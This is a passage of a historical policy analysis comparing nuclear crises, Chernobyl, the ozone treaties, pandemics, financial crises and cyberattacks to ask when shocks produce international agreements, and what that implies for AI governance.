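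Simon Miles, in *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020), used archives from across the former Warsaw Pact and came to the opposite conclusion. He found that the Soviet intelligence project for detecting a surprise attack was still in early development in 1983, and he argues that Soviet leaders never considered striking first. His evidence is hard to dismiss because it comes from the Soviet side, whose intentions are in question. But the advisory board also described a Warsaw Pact military response "unparalleled in scale", in a passage that the National Security Archive quotes, and that response still needs some explanation.

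President Reagan's beliefs matter more for the treaty than Soviet generals' intentions. According to documents from the National Security Archive, Reagan came to suspect that Soviet leaders were "scared of us" and wanted to meet them face to face. Able Archer was one of several influences on him. The Week's *The Soviet War Scare of 1983* notes that he received his first briefing on American nuclear war plans at about the same time. He wrote in his diary that *The Day After*, a television film about a Soviet nuclear attack on a town in Kansas, left him "greatly depressed". In January 1984 he gave a noticeably more conciliatory speech about relations with Moscow.

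The scare nevertheless does not explain the INF Treaty well. The treaty eliminated all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Reagan had proposed its core, the "zero option", in November 1981, two years before Able Archer. Later in the same month as the exercise, the Soviet Union walked out of the missile talks as the new American missiles arrived.

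Reagan's change of mind had opened a policy window only in Washington. Soviet leaders also feared war. Yuri Andropov, the Soviet leader at the time, had told Harriman that summer that war "could happen through miscalculation". But neither he nor his successor, Konstantin Chernenko, accepted Reagan's terms.

Mikhail Gorbachev came to power in March 1985, and arms talks resumed that month. At the Reykjavik summit in October 1986, he still insisted that a missile deal depended on limits to Reagan's planned missile defences. He dropped the condition in February 1987, and he and Reagan signed the deal that December.

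Economic strain helps to explain why Gorbachev wanted calmer relations. The military consumed a very large share of Soviet output, and the price of oil, the country's main source of foreign currency, collapsed in 1986. Economic strain explains less about this treaty, because the missiles were a small part of military spending and Gorbachev's predecessors had also governed a stagnating economy. Gorbachev also accepted inspectors on Soviet soil, which Khrushchev had refused even after the Cuban missile crisis. The inspectors used neutron measurements to tell a banned missile from a permitted one that looked the same from outside, as Fujimoto and Benz describe in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026). The change of leader is the most convincing single cause of the treaty. The scare was at most one reason Reagan was ready to respond.

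In any case, the scare's effect was limited because few people outside the two governments knew about it. Other near misses had even less effect. By later accounts, officers on a Soviet submarine near Cuba argued on 27 October 1962 over whether to fire a nuclear torpedo. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that a warning of incoming American missiles was false. The public learned of both incidents only after the Cold War, so neither could create pressure for an agreement. An AI incident that a company or government hid would not create such pressure either.

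### How far the comparison carries to AI

Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics object that AI has uses throughout the economy, that software is hard to detect, and that private companies lead its development. Hatz replies that a comparison can be useful even if the two technologies are not very similar. It can supply concepts such as deterrence, identify failed approaches to avoid, and make bold proposals easier to discuss, as the 1946 Baruch Plan for international control of atomic energy has done.

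This is a good defence of studying nuclear history, but it gives less support to the argument from crisis. That argument rests on a prediction that one kind of event will cause another, which does depend on the two situations being alike in the ways that mattered.

By 1962 the American and Soviet governments had known for seventeen years what a nuclear weapon does to a city, so the missile crisis only had to convince their leaders that this could soon happen to their own cities. Several works in Hatz's review point out that AI has had no equivalent of Hiroshima and that experts disagree about its risks. An AI incident might therefore have to prove that the danger exists as well as make leaders afraid of it.

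Hatz also reports that Boudreaux and colleagues argue the NPT became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other. They think a comparable AI agreement is unlikely until the major powers share an idea of what stability would look like. The test ban talks also suggest that the weaker side may refuse inspections because they would reveal how weak it is. China could refuse them for the same reason if it believed it was well behind in AI.

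Verification is also harder for AI. Fujimoto and Benz point out that nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements that experts on both sides can check, and that no comparable method can detect a harmful AI system before it does damage. Some researchers in Hatz's review would monitor advanced chips instead. Baker argues that this could make AI verification about as manageable as nuclear verification. Sastry and colleagues are more cautious, because chips give off no radiation and anyone who obtains a trained model can copy it.

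An AI equivalent of the partial test ban would cover activities that each government can observe for itself, perhaps the construction of very large data centres. It would not cover improvements in algorithms, which could continue as underground nuclear testing did after 1963.

The parties to an AI agreement would also be different. Kennedy and Khrushchev could order an end to atmospheric tests because their governments owned the bombs. China was not a party to the bilateral Cold War treaties, opposed the test ban and did not join the NPT until the 1990s. The American and Russian habit of negotiating limits has also weakened. The United States left the INF Treaty in 2019, and New START, which limited the two countries' nuclear warheads, expired in February 2026.

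The sample is small, and it is somewhat misleading because these crises are famous for having ended in agreements. As the U-2 and Berlin crises suggest, the share followed by agreements would be smaller if all nuclear scares were counted.

Advocates should worry most that AI changes faster than nuclear missiles did. The missiles under negotiation in 1987 were much the same as those of 1981, so a proposal from 1981 was still worth signing six years later, when the Soviet Union had a leader willing to accept it. Four years passed between Able Archer and the INF Treaty, about the same as between ChatGPT's release and December 2026. Even the quick response to the Cuban missile crisis relied on a draft that had taken nearly four years of talks to produce.

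## Accidents and other shocks that led to international rules

The hotline agreement came eight months after the Cuban missile crisis. Governments adopted two binding conventions within five months of the 1986 accident at the Chernobyl nuclear plant. Wilkinson and colleagues cite the conventions as an example of cooperation that Cold War tensions had blocked until a disaster forced it. At least in terms of speed, Chernobyl is the best example for the argument that crises make binding agreements possible.

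### Chernobyl

On 26 April 1986, operators at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, were testing how long a turbine could power the cooling pumps if the plant lost its electricity supply. They had disabled the automatic shutdown systems. The reactor became unstable, its power surged, and explosions tore it open. Radioactive material escaped for about ten days. Radiation had killed 28 people by July, and the Soviet authorities evacuated about 115,000 people that year.

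The Soviet government did not warn its neighbours. On the morning of 28 April, radiation alarms sounded at the Forsmark nuclear plant in Sweden, although the plant had no leak. Sweden's radiation protection institute, the SSI, heard at around 10 a.m. A defence laboratory then analysed an air filter from Stockholm and found the mixture of radioactive elements that a reactor accident produces. Weather data showed that the air had come from the Soviet Union. By about 1 p.m. Swedish experts had a short list of Soviet reactor sites that included Chernobyl, according to SSI's *Chernobyl* (1986). Attribution, meaning establishing what caused an event and who is responsible, had taken about three hours. It was quick partly because Sweden already had a network of air samplers for checking compliance with nuclear test bans.

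Soviet nuclear officials at first said they knew of no incident, according to RFE/RL's *Chernobyl a radioactive emergency alarm has come from Denmark*. Bowdoin College's *Chernobyl in the News April-May 1986* recounts from newspapers of the time that the first Soviet public statement was 44 words long and came only after Sweden had spent a day demanding information. On 14 May Mikhail Gorbachev went on television and accused Western governments of exploiting the accident, but he also called for stronger international rules on notification, assistance and plant safety.

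A week later, the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body for civil nuclear power, ordered work on two conventions. Experts from 62 countries drafted them in Vienna between 21 July and 15 August, according to the IAEA's *Measures to Strengthen International Co-operation in Nuclear Safety and Radiological Protection* (1986). The agency's members adopted both on 26 September. One requires a state to notify others of a nuclear accident that may affect them, and the other sets up a system for requesting and offering help. The notification convention entered into force just a month later, because it needed the consent of only three states. The assistance convention followed in February 1987.

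The IAEA already existed, which saved a great deal of time. The Soviet Union was a member, so nobody had to persuade it to attend a conference called by its Cold War opponents. The agency also had technical and legal staff. The IAEA has noted that its Statute does not expressly mention drafting conventions, but it did not need an explicit mandate to do so.

The drafters also had existing guidelines to work from. Between 1981 and 1984, after the Three Mile Island accident, the United States tried to persuade other governments to negotiate a convention on emergency assistance. The effort failed, and the IAEA instead published voluntary guidelines on assistance in 1984 and on notification in 1985. According to GAO's *Nuclear Power Safety*, a review by the US Congress's audit office, the board gave instructions in May 1986 to incorporate both sets. The IAEA's published record of the negotiations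 includes the guidelines alongside the working drafts.

Before Chernobyl, many of the same governments had rejected a binding convention with much the same content in the same organisation. They accepted one within months of the accident. The Cuban missile crisis offers no before-and-after comparison as clear as this. GAO, however, attributes the earlier resistance to many governments' fear that a convention would intrude on domestic matters such as safety regulation, not to Cold War tension. The accident overcame that fear, partly because the Soviet Union had just ignored the voluntary guidelines.

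It overcame the fear only for rules that required very little. Stephen Burns, a US nuclear regulator, explains in the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Nuclear Law Bulletin No. 101* (2018) that negotiators put off the question of how safe reactors should be because it might have turned the talks into a dispute over Soviet designs. The duty to notify applies only to a release that could be of "radiological safety significance" for another state, and the state where the accident happens decides whether it is. Burns notes that this leaves some doubt about whether the convention would have made the Soviet Union report Chernobyl. France and Italy had the same worry. The US State Department replied that a numerical threshold would require instant calculations from poor data. That is a reasonable point about emergencies, but the vague wording still gives an embarrassed government an excuse to wait.

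Nuclear weapons were an even more sensitive subject. Until the day before the experts finished, the American delegate had instructions to oppose even implicit references to them. The compromise was an article under which states *may* report other nuclear accidents. The IAEA's *Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident* is similarly loose, because each state decides whether it can help and on what terms.

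Rules that required more of states took much longer. Austria, Finland and West Germany proposed mandatory safety standards with inspections, which the United States and many other members resisted. The Convention on Nuclear Safety, adopted in 1994, relies instead on states reviewing each other's reports. Governments took eleven years after the accident to revise one of the two main treaties on compensation for nuclear damage and sixteen to revise the other. The cost and intrusiveness of the rules probably explain why some took longer than others. The level of alarm cannot explain it, because all these negotiations followed the same disaster.

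The notification convention now has 136 parties, including the United States, China and Russia, according to NEA's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident*. It essentially gives states a channel for reporting nuclear accidents and a legal duty to use it, so an AI treaty modelled on it would bind states without restraining developers.

### The ozone layer

The ozone treaties did restrict an industry, and they took much longer. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in spray cans, refrigerators and foams, were drifting into the stratosphere. Sunlight would break them apart there and release chlorine, which destroys ozone. The ozone layer absorbs ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978, as did a few other countries, but other uses of CFCs kept growing.

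Treaty talks began in 1982 under the UN Environment Programme. The United States, Canada and the Nordic countries wanted all countries to ban CFC sprays, as most of them already had. The European Community preferred a cap on production capacity, which its producers could meet easily because they had capacity to spare. In March 1985 governments settled for the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer, which required cooperation on research but no cuts. They also agreed to keep working on a protocol to control CFCs, which they aimed to finish in 1987.

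Two months later, Joseph Farman and two colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone above their station had fallen by more than a third. No model had predicted this "ozone hole". Negotiations on the protocol resumed in December 1986. Twenty-four countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987. It committed industrial countries to halving their use of the main CFCs by 1999.

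The framework convention and the plan for a protocol both came before the paper on the ozone hole, so the popular account, in which the hole's discovery led to a treaty two years later, gets the order partly wrong. Whether the hole made the protocol stronger is disputed. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, says in *Ozone Diplomacy* that the talks relied on global models and did not discuss Antarctica, because scientists had not yet established what caused the hole. Some suspected changes in winds or solar activity. Two weeks after the signing, scientists announced the aircraft measurements that implicated chlorine.

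Karen Litfin argues in *Ozone Discourses* that the ozone hole mattered anyway, because it made precaution seem reasonable to people who would otherwise have waited for proof. Both accounts can be largely right. Benedick knew what was said in the negotiating room, but what was said there is weak evidence of why ministers had become willing to accept cuts. The 50 percent figure, however, looks like an ordinary compromise between the United States, which had sought cuts of up to 95 percent, and the Europeans, who had initially wanted little more than a freeze.

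The effect of the hole is easier to see after 1987. In March 1988 an international panel of scientists reported that ozone was also declining over the northern hemisphere and that CFCs were the main cause of the hole. Within days DuPont, the largest producer, promised to stop making CFCs. In 1990 the parties agreed to phase them out completely by 2000. Once scientists had settled the cause, governments could tighten an existing treaty, which was much quicker than starting a new one.

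Contrary to many simplified accounts, DuPont had no profitable substitute for CFCs ready in 1987. It had stopped most of its research on substitutes around 1980, when regulation seemed unlikely, and in 1986 it estimated that it would need about five years to bring them to market. It still came out in favour of international limits that year. A lawsuit by an environmental group had put pressure on the US Environmental Protection Agency to consider new domestic rules, and American producers did not want to face limits that their European competitors escaped. A treaty would also create a market for the substitutes.

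American industry wanted a treaty on CFCs in large part because it faced the prospect of domestic limits. This is a counterexample to the argument by Wilkinson and colleagues that Washington has no reason to accept treaty limits on AI that it could impose by itself. The comparison depends on companies believing that domestic rules are coming, which American AI companies had little reason to believe for most of 2025.

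President Reagan disliked regulation, and his administration was split over limiting ozone-depleting chemicals. The State Department and the Environmental Protection Agency wanted deep cuts, while Interior Secretary Donald Hodel reportedly suggested that people wear hats and sunglasses instead. But the president's own economic advisers found that the benefits of preventing skin cancer far exceeded the cost of controls, and in June 1987 Reagan approved a strong negotiating position. The Senate consented to the Montreal Protocol in March 1988 by 83 votes to none.

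The drafters also gave countries an economic reason to join. Parties could not import CFCs from countries outside the protocol, and they could later ban imports of products containing them. The protocol needed eleven ratifications from states that together accounted for at least two-thirds of world consumption, so it could not take effect without most of the big users. It entered into force in January 1989. Despite the trade measures, China and India held back until the richer parties agreed in 1990 to create a fund to help pay for the transition. The parties have now phased out about 98 percent of ozone-depleting substances compared with 1990 levels.

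The discovery of the ozone hole was frightening, but it came after eleven years of research and three years of negotiation. Most of the features that made the Montreal Protocol work had little to do with the hole.

### Ships, an epidemic and a banking collapse

Four other shocks led to international rules within three years. The lags in the table run to the adoption of each text.

| Shock | Result | Lag | Binding? | What existed beforehand |
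|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sinking of the *Titanic*, April 1912 | Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea, January 1914 | 1 year 9 months | Yes in form, but it never entered into force | National lifeboat rules and a 1906 radio convention |
| *Torrey Canyon* oil spill, March 1967 | Two conventions on oil pollution, November 1969 | 2 years 8 months | Yes, from 1975 | A 1954 oil pollution treaty and a UN shipping agency |
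| SARS epidemic, global alert in March 2003 | Revised International Health Regulations, May 2005 | 2 years 2 months | Yes, from 2007 | Regulations from 1969 and a revision under way since 1995 |
| Failure of the bank Lehman Brothers, September 2008 | G20 leaders' summit, November 2008 | 2 months | No | Meetings of G20 finance ministers since 1999 |
| The same | Financial Stability Board, April 2009 | 7 months | No | The Financial Stability Forum, founded in 1999 |
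| The same | Basel III bank standards, December 2010 | 2 years 3 months | No | Two earlier Basel standards, from 1988 and 2004 |

More than 1,500 people died on the *Titanic*, which had lifeboat places for only about half of those on board. This was legal because British rules had not kept up with the size of ships. The 1914 convention required a lifeboat place for everyone, a continuous radio watch on large passenger ships and a patrol to look for icebergs. Hardly anyone opposed it, but the First World War began after it was signed and before it was due to take effect in July 1915, and it never came into force. Some countries adopted parts of it anyway, and the ice patrol continued after the war. Governments wrote a replacement in 1929.

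The *Torrey Canyon*, a tanker registered in Liberia, ran aground off Cornwall and polluted British and French beaches. The British government bombed the wreck to burn off the oil, although its right to act against a foreign ship in international waters was unclear. The two 1969 conventions addressed legal problems the spill had exposed by letting coastal states intervene in such cases and making shipowners liable for the damage. Rules on how tankers are built and run, which cost the industry more, followed the slower pattern seen after Chernobyl. Governments agreed on them in 1973 and revised them in 1978 after more tanker accidents, but they took effect only in 1983.

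SARS was a new respiratory disease that killed nearly 800 people. Chinese officials played down the outbreak for months, but international law did not oblige them to report it, because the World Health Organization (WHO) regulations then in force covered only cholera, plague and yellow fever. WHO members had asked for a revision in 1995, but work on it had been slow. The 2005 version requires states to report any possible international health emergency within 24 hours of assessing it. The regulations bind every member that does not reject them by a deadline, so they can take effect without waiting for ratifications.

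China accepted the new duty, as the Soviet Union had accepted one after Chernobyl. Soon after being caught hiding an accident, both secretive governments agreed to disclose future ones. This is mildly encouraging for a binding duty to report AI incidents. However, the WHO cannot punish a state that stays silent, and agreeing to report accidents is far easier for states than agreeing to stop an activity.

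The financial crisis is the hardest case to classify. Wilkinson and colleagues present it as a success because the major economies suffered bank failures at the same time and understood how the losses were spreading. They also point out that most of the work went to existing institutions. The Financial Stability Board, which monitors risks to the financial system, replaced a weaker forum. Basel III, which requires banks to hold more capital against losses, built on standards that central banks and regulators had been writing for decades.

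Basel III is not binding under international law, but national regulators put it into effect through their own rules, and most major financial centres follow it, including those of the United States and China. It has probably done more to change how private companies behave in those two countries than the binding conventions adopted after Chernobyl. Banks have a strong reason to comply because they need the trust of investors and foreign regulators. An AI developer may not need foreign approval in the same way, particularly if its main customers are at home.

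### What the successes have in common

In every case, specialists or officials had worked on the problem before the shock, and in most cases part of the new text came from an existing one. The states that mattered usually belonged to an organisation that could bring them together, except after the *Titanic* sank, when Britain invited other governments to a conference in London. The harm, or the risk of it, crossed borders. The first rules cost the most powerful governments little. The Montreal Protocol was the most expensive, but by 1987 the American government expected to gain from it and the largest CFC producer had stopped resisting.

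Governments do not seem to need complete proof of the cause before they agree on rules. Such proof came within hours at Forsmark and helped a great deal, but they signed the Montreal Protocol before anyone had explained the ozone hole.

A tentative hypothesis is that a shock leads to binding rules within about three years when the states whose agreement is needed have somewhere to meet, much of the content of the rules already exists, and the strongest states can comply without giving up much. The financial crisis suggests that the same conditions may instead produce non-binding rules if regulators can act through national law.

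Like the nuclear crises, these cases are well known because they ended in rules, so they cannot confirm the hypothesis. They also provide little evidence about whether rivals would give up something they consider vital to their security. Chernobyl came closest to testing this, and the nuclear powers kept their weapons out of the treaty. It would seriously weaken the hypothesis if other shocks had met all three conditions and still led to no rules.

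## Crises that produced weak agreements or none

The Three Mile Island accident met all three conditions in that hypothesis and still led to no binding rules. In March 1979 a cooling fault and operators' mistakes partly melted the core of a reactor in Pennsylvania. Little radiation escaped, but about 140,000 people left the area. The IAEA could have hosted talks, a 1963 Nordic agreement on emergency assistance was available as a model text, and the United States wanted a convention, though many other governments resisted it.

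Reform after the Three Mile Island accident was almost entirely domestic. American regulators tightened the rules on operator training and emergency planning, and the power companies set up an institute through which they inspected each other's plants. Foreign governments sent observers and reviewed their own rules, but they saw the accident as an American failure that Americans were fixing. Many changed their minds only after fallout from Chernobyl landed on their farms. The hypothesis therefore needs a fourth condition, that the harm crosses borders.

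### Fukushima

In March 2011 a tsunami cut the power to the cooling systems of the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan, and three reactors melted down. The accident received the highest rating on the international scale, the same as Chernobyl, and more than 150,000 people had to leave their homes. Within six months the IAEA's members had endorsed a voluntary action plan.

Switzerland wanted more, so it proposed an amendment to the Convention on Nuclear Safety requiring countries to design new plants to avoid long-term contamination of the surrounding land. Operators of existing plants would have to make improvements with the same aim. In 2014 the convention's parties voted to send the proposal to a diplomatic conference, which met in Vienna in February 2015.

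The United States led the opposition, arguing that ratification would take years and leave the parties with different obligations, since an amendment binds only the states that ratify it. The legal point was fair, but the United States also had about a hundred reactors, most of them decades old, and the Swiss text could have required expensive upgrades. The conference instead adopted the nonbinding Vienna Declaration on Nuclear Safety, which keeps the Swiss objective for new plants and calls for "reasonably practicable" improvements to old ones. The EU had put a similar objective into binding law the year before, so the idea was at least workable.

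After Fukushima, as after Three Mile Island, other governments could treat the fault as domestic. The chairman of the Japanese parliament's inquiry called the disaster "made in Japan". Serious contamination on land was also confined to Japan, and the Vienna conference took place nearly four years after the accident.

### Bhopal

In December 1984 a pesticide plant in the Indian city of Bhopal leaked methyl isocyanate, a highly toxic gas that killed several thousand people and injured hundreds of thousands. The plant belonged to the Indian subsidiary of an American company, Union Carbide, which blamed sabotage by a worker. Critics blamed poor maintenance and safety systems that were out of use. An American judge sent the victims' claims back to India in 1986, and the company settled with the Indian government for $470 million in 1989.

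The main American reform came in 1986, after a much smaller leak at a Union Carbide plant in West Virginia. Congress required companies to tell local communities about the dangerous chemicals they kept. The International Labour Organization, the UN agency for labour standards, did not adopt a convention on major industrial accidents until 1993. About twenty states have ratified it, but the United States and China have not.

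A fire at a Sandoz chemical warehouse near Basel in November 1986 killed nobody, but it poisoned the Rhine downstream through France, West Germany and the Netherlands. Within a year the countries along the river had agreed on a programme to clean it up, and in 1992 European governments adopted a convention on industrial accidents whose effects cross borders. Bhopal's victims, by contrast, were poor and lived in one country. The governments that could have pushed for a treaty after Bhopal had little to fear from the accident and had chemical companies of their own to protect.

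### WannaCry

WannaCry was a malicious program that encrypted a computer's files and demanded a ransom. In May 2017 it infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day. Wilkinson and colleagues cite an estimate of $8 billion for the worldwide damage, including £92 million for Britain's National Health Service, whose hospitals had to cancel appointments. A security researcher stopped the spread that evening by buying a domain name. Microsoft had issued a fix for the flaw WannaCry exploited two months earlier, but many organisations had not installed it.

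After the WannaCry attack in May 2017, Britain centralised its response to cyberattacks and its new National Cyber Security Centre gained standing, but no treaty followed. Wilkinson and colleagues attribute this to the lack of any institution with jurisdiction or a prepared procedure. That seems only partly right, because a UN group of government experts was already discussing how international law applies to cyberattacks. The group broke up in June 2017 without a consensus report. The idea of a treaty was also already in circulation, since Microsoft's president had proposed a "Digital Geneva Convention" that February.

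The powerful states did not want to give up their cyberweapons. WannaCry used a flaw that the US National Security Agency had found and kept secret for its own operations. Hackers had stolen the agency's tool for exploiting the flaw and published it before the attack. The United States formally blamed North Korea in December 2017, and North Korea denied responsibility. A treaty against such attacks would have restrained the American, Russian and Chinese governments at least as much as the culprit.

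Wilkinson and colleagues credit the attack with clarifying that hospitals and other critical infrastructure are off limits. This was a modest gain, because UN experts had already agreed in 2015 on a non-binding norm against damaging critical infrastructure. The UN adopted a cybercrime convention in 2024, but it grew out of a Russian initiative and mainly concerns cooperation between police forces.

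### COVID-19 and the Pandemic Agreement

COVID-19 did far more damage than any of these. Wilkinson and colleagues cite estimates of 19 to 36 million excess deaths. Every major power suffered, the WHO already existed, and the regulations its members had adopted after SARS required them to report outbreaks.

Disputes over blame for the pandemic began almost at once. China detected the first cases in Wuhan in 2019, and scientists still dispute whether the virus came from animals or from a laboratory. After Australia called for an independent inquiry in April 2020, China restricted imports of Australian barley, wine and other goods. President Trump accused the WHO of deferring to Beijing and began withdrawing the United States from it that year. Joe Biden reversed the decision, and Trump restarted the process on the first day of his second term. CDC's *United States Completes WHO Withdrawal*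 (2026) lists the organisation's "mishandling" of a pandemic "that arose out of Wuhan, China" as the first reason. According to CIDRAP's *US formally withdraws from World Health Organization, leaving debt*, the WHO does not regard the withdrawal as complete while the United States owes it $278 million.

Countries had a separate quarrel over vaccines, because rich countries bought most of the early doses. COVAX, the scheme for sharing vaccines with poorer countries, had planned to deliver two billion doses by the end of 2021 but delivered about half that many. Fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose by then.

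WHO members decided to negotiate a pandemic agreement in December 2021, nearly two years after the outbreak began, and missed their first deadline in May 2024. A committee approved the text on 19 May 2025 by 124 votes to none. Eleven countries abstained, including Russia, Italy and Iran, according to IISD's *WHO Member States Adopt Pandemic Agreement*, and the full assembly adopted the agreement by consensus the next day. The United States sent no delegates to the assembly, as Pharmaceutical Technology reported.

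The Pandemic Agreement is a treaty, but it binds no state yet. Negotiators left the hardest subject, how to share pathogens and the products made from them, to an annex. According to WHO (2025), states cannot sign the agreement until the World Health Assembly adopts that annex. Sixty states must then ratify the agreement before it enters into force.

Under the annex, a country that finds a dangerous pathogen is meant to share samples and genetic data quickly, and companies that use them are meant to share benefits in return. In a pandemic, participating manufacturers would make about 20 percent of their production of vaccines, tests and medicines available to the WHO, at least half of it as a donation. Developing countries fear that they will hand over the pathogens and then wait for the vaccines, as they did in 2021. *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks* (Cullinan,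 2026) describes an African proposal to prevent this. Samples and data would stay in the country or region that found them, and a manufacturer would have to sign a benefit-sharing contract with the WHO to get access. One objection is that manufacturers may be able to get the genetic sequences elsewhere. Pakistan replied that this is no substitute for timely, lawful and traceable access.

Members missed the May 2026 deadline for the annex and gave themselves up to another year (WHO, 2026). In September, delegates could not agree on what counts as a "pathogen with pandemic potential" (Ramakrishnan, 2026, *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*). News.at's *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen* (2026) reported considerable progress but no deal at the ninth round, which ended on 13 November. Further rounds will follow from January to March. If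 members meet their new target of May 2027, the agreement will open for signature more than seven years after the WHO declared an emergency.

Wilkinson and colleagues put most of the blame on the dispute over the virus's origin, distrust of experts and accusations between governments. These factors explain the American absence well but the deadlock over the annex poorly, because the delegates in Geneva are arguing about who gets vaccines and on what terms. They would have the same argument even if everyone agreed on where the virus came from.

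The same paper also says that the pandemic produced "little or no durable international architecture", which is too harsh. In June 2024 WHO members amended the International Health Regulations to add a new level of alert for pandemics. The amendments, which deal largely with information and coordination, have bound most members since September 2025, although the United States rejected them. After the pandemic, largely the same governments in the same organisation accepted new duties to inform and coordinate but stalled over sharing scarce goods. Governments also took longer to agree on safety rules than on notification rules after Chernobyl.

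### Attention that runs out

The pandemic talks also suffered from bad timing, a problem the economist Anthony Downs described in *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972). He argued that public concern about many problems follows an "issue-attention cycle". At first only experts worry. Then some event alarms the public, which is briefly enthusiastic about solving the problem. People gradually realise what a solution would cost and who would have to give something up. Interest declines and another issue replaces the first, though concern about the first may return.

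Diplomats finished the Chernobyl conventions within five months, while the public was still alarmed, but WHO members did not decide to negotiate a pandemic agreement until the pandemic's second winter, when the damage was already clear. Health Policy Watch's *Pandemic Agreement Negotiator Warns Against Losing Momentum* (2026) quotes Anne-Claire Amprou, the French diplomat who co-chaired the last stage of the original talks and has now returned to help lead those on the annex. She recalled that wars and the American withdrawal repeatedly hindered the negotiations, and warned that when talks run long, the diplomats and health experts who began them leave.

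Downs thought that institutions created during the enthusiastic phase usually outlive it, and the WHO talks have continued without much public pressure. But once voters are no longer frightened, negotiators have less to offer a government that dislikes the text.

### Five conditions and nine cases

People who compare such crises tend to end up with a list of conditions for an agreement. A typical list has five:

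1. An institution already exists that can bring the necessary states together and has the technical staff to draft rules.
2. Investigators can establish what caused the harm and who was responsible.
3. The harm crosses borders.
4. The politics are aligned, so that the main governments' interests do not pull them apart.
5. A solution is available, such as a draft text or a tested technical measure.

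The table applies the list to four successes and five failures. The entries are judgments, and several could reasonably be different.

| Crisis | Institution | Attribution | Cross-border harm | Aligned politics | Solution | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone hole, 1985 | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly | Binding cuts in 2 years 4 months |
| Chernobyl, 1986 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Two binding conventions in 5 months |
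| SARS, 2003 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Binding regulations in 2 years 2 months |
| Financial crisis, 2008 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Non-binding standards that most major financial centres apply |
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes | Domestic reform and voluntary guidelines |
| Bhopal, 1984 | Partly | Partly | No | No | Partly | A convention after 8 years, with few parties |
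| Fukushima, 2011 | Yes | Yes | Little | No | Yes | Voluntary plan and a declaration |
| WannaCry, 2017 | Partly | Partly | Yes | No | Partly | Stronger national agencies, no treaty |
| COVID-19, 2020 | Yes | No | Yes | No | Partly | Amended regulations, and a treaty not yet open for signature |

Aligned politics perfectly separates the two groups, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because analysts usually infer that governments were aligned from the fact that they agreed. If the Vienna conference had adopted the Swiss amendment, this table would probably list politics after Fukushima as aligned.

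Of the other four conditions, cross-border harm best distinguishes the successes from the failures. It was present in all the successes and clearly present in only two of the failures. An institution existed in most of the failures too. Clear attribution did not lead to a strong agreement after Three Mile Island or Fukushima, and governments signed the ozone protocol without it. The Swiss proposal failed even though its text was finished.

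Wilkinson and colleagues propose four factors: framing, authority, channels for coordination and incentives. The last two largely match conditions described above. Framing is a useful addition because it describes what went wrong when governments saw nuclear accidents as somebody else's failure. Authority is more relevant to national responses than to international agreements. In 2008 central banks and finance ministries could use emergency powers at home, but nobody has such powers over sovereign states.

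WannaCry and COVID-19 are the two failures that a lack of cross-border harm cannot explain. For these, it helps to replace "aligned politics" with the earlier hypothesis's condition that an agreement require little sacrifice from the strongest states, which an observer could judge before talks begin. A ban on cyberattacks would take weapons away from those states, and the pathogen annex would oblige countries with large drug companies to share vaccines during an emergency. The ozone protocol also required sacrifices, but the United States expected to gain more than it lost.

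Two conditions together fit the outcomes of all nine cases: the harm crosses borders, and the strongest states lose little, on balance, from an agreement. For AI incidents, the second condition looks much harder to meet than the first.

### Problems with the method

That fit is weak evidence for the rule. Five yes-or-no conditions can combine in 32 ways, and there are only nine cases, so several simple rules would fit them about equally well, and this one was chosen after the outcomes were known. The entries in the table were also scored with hindsight. Anyone who scores "available solution" for Chernobyl already knows that the IAEA's guidelines turned into conventions. Comparisons within a single crisis, such as between the amended health regulations and the pathogen annex, are better evidence because the disaster, the organisation and most of the governments stay the same, and mainly the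 demand changes.

The choice of cases is a bigger problem. Wilkinson and colleagues chose their three main cases to show different kinds of response, and they say their chapter is not a comprehensive audit. Most other writers pick well-known crises, which favours those that ended in treaties. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10 out of 100 serious crises lead to binding rules, and that the literature discusses 8 of those 10 but only 4 of the other 90. A reader who saw 8 successes in 12 cases would conclude that two-thirds of serious crises lead to binding rules, when the true figure is one in ten.

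Considering forgotten cases could also change which conditions seem to matter. The Ebola epidemic of 2014–16 killed more than 11,000 people, nearly all of them in Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone. The harm crossed borders and the WHO could have hosted talks, yet no new binding agreement followed. Together with Bhopal and the Rhine, this suggests that it matters a good deal whose borders the harm crosses. The 2010 *Deepwater Horizon* oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico led to new American rules but no global treaty on offshore drilling.

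A fairer test would start from a list of crises chosen without regard to their outcomes, such as every epidemic, industrial accident and cyberattack since 1945 above a fixed level of damage. People who did not know the outcomes would then score the conditions. The list would still omit near misses that governments kept secret.

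## New technologies that set off arms races instead of agreements

When a government sees a rival's new weapon work, it learns that the weapon is possible and that the rival may soon have more. This may frighten its officials, but the most obvious way for them to feel safer is to build the weapon too, and their fear makes it easier to get the money. A successful weapons test mostly worries the countries that do not yet have the weapon, whereas Chernobyl made reactors look dangerous to the countries that owned them.

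### The atomic bomb and the Baruch Plan

*International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) describes the years after Hiroshima as a rare time when great powers seriously discussed how to avoid an arms race. Influential people in the United States, then the only country with the bomb, even considered giving it up.

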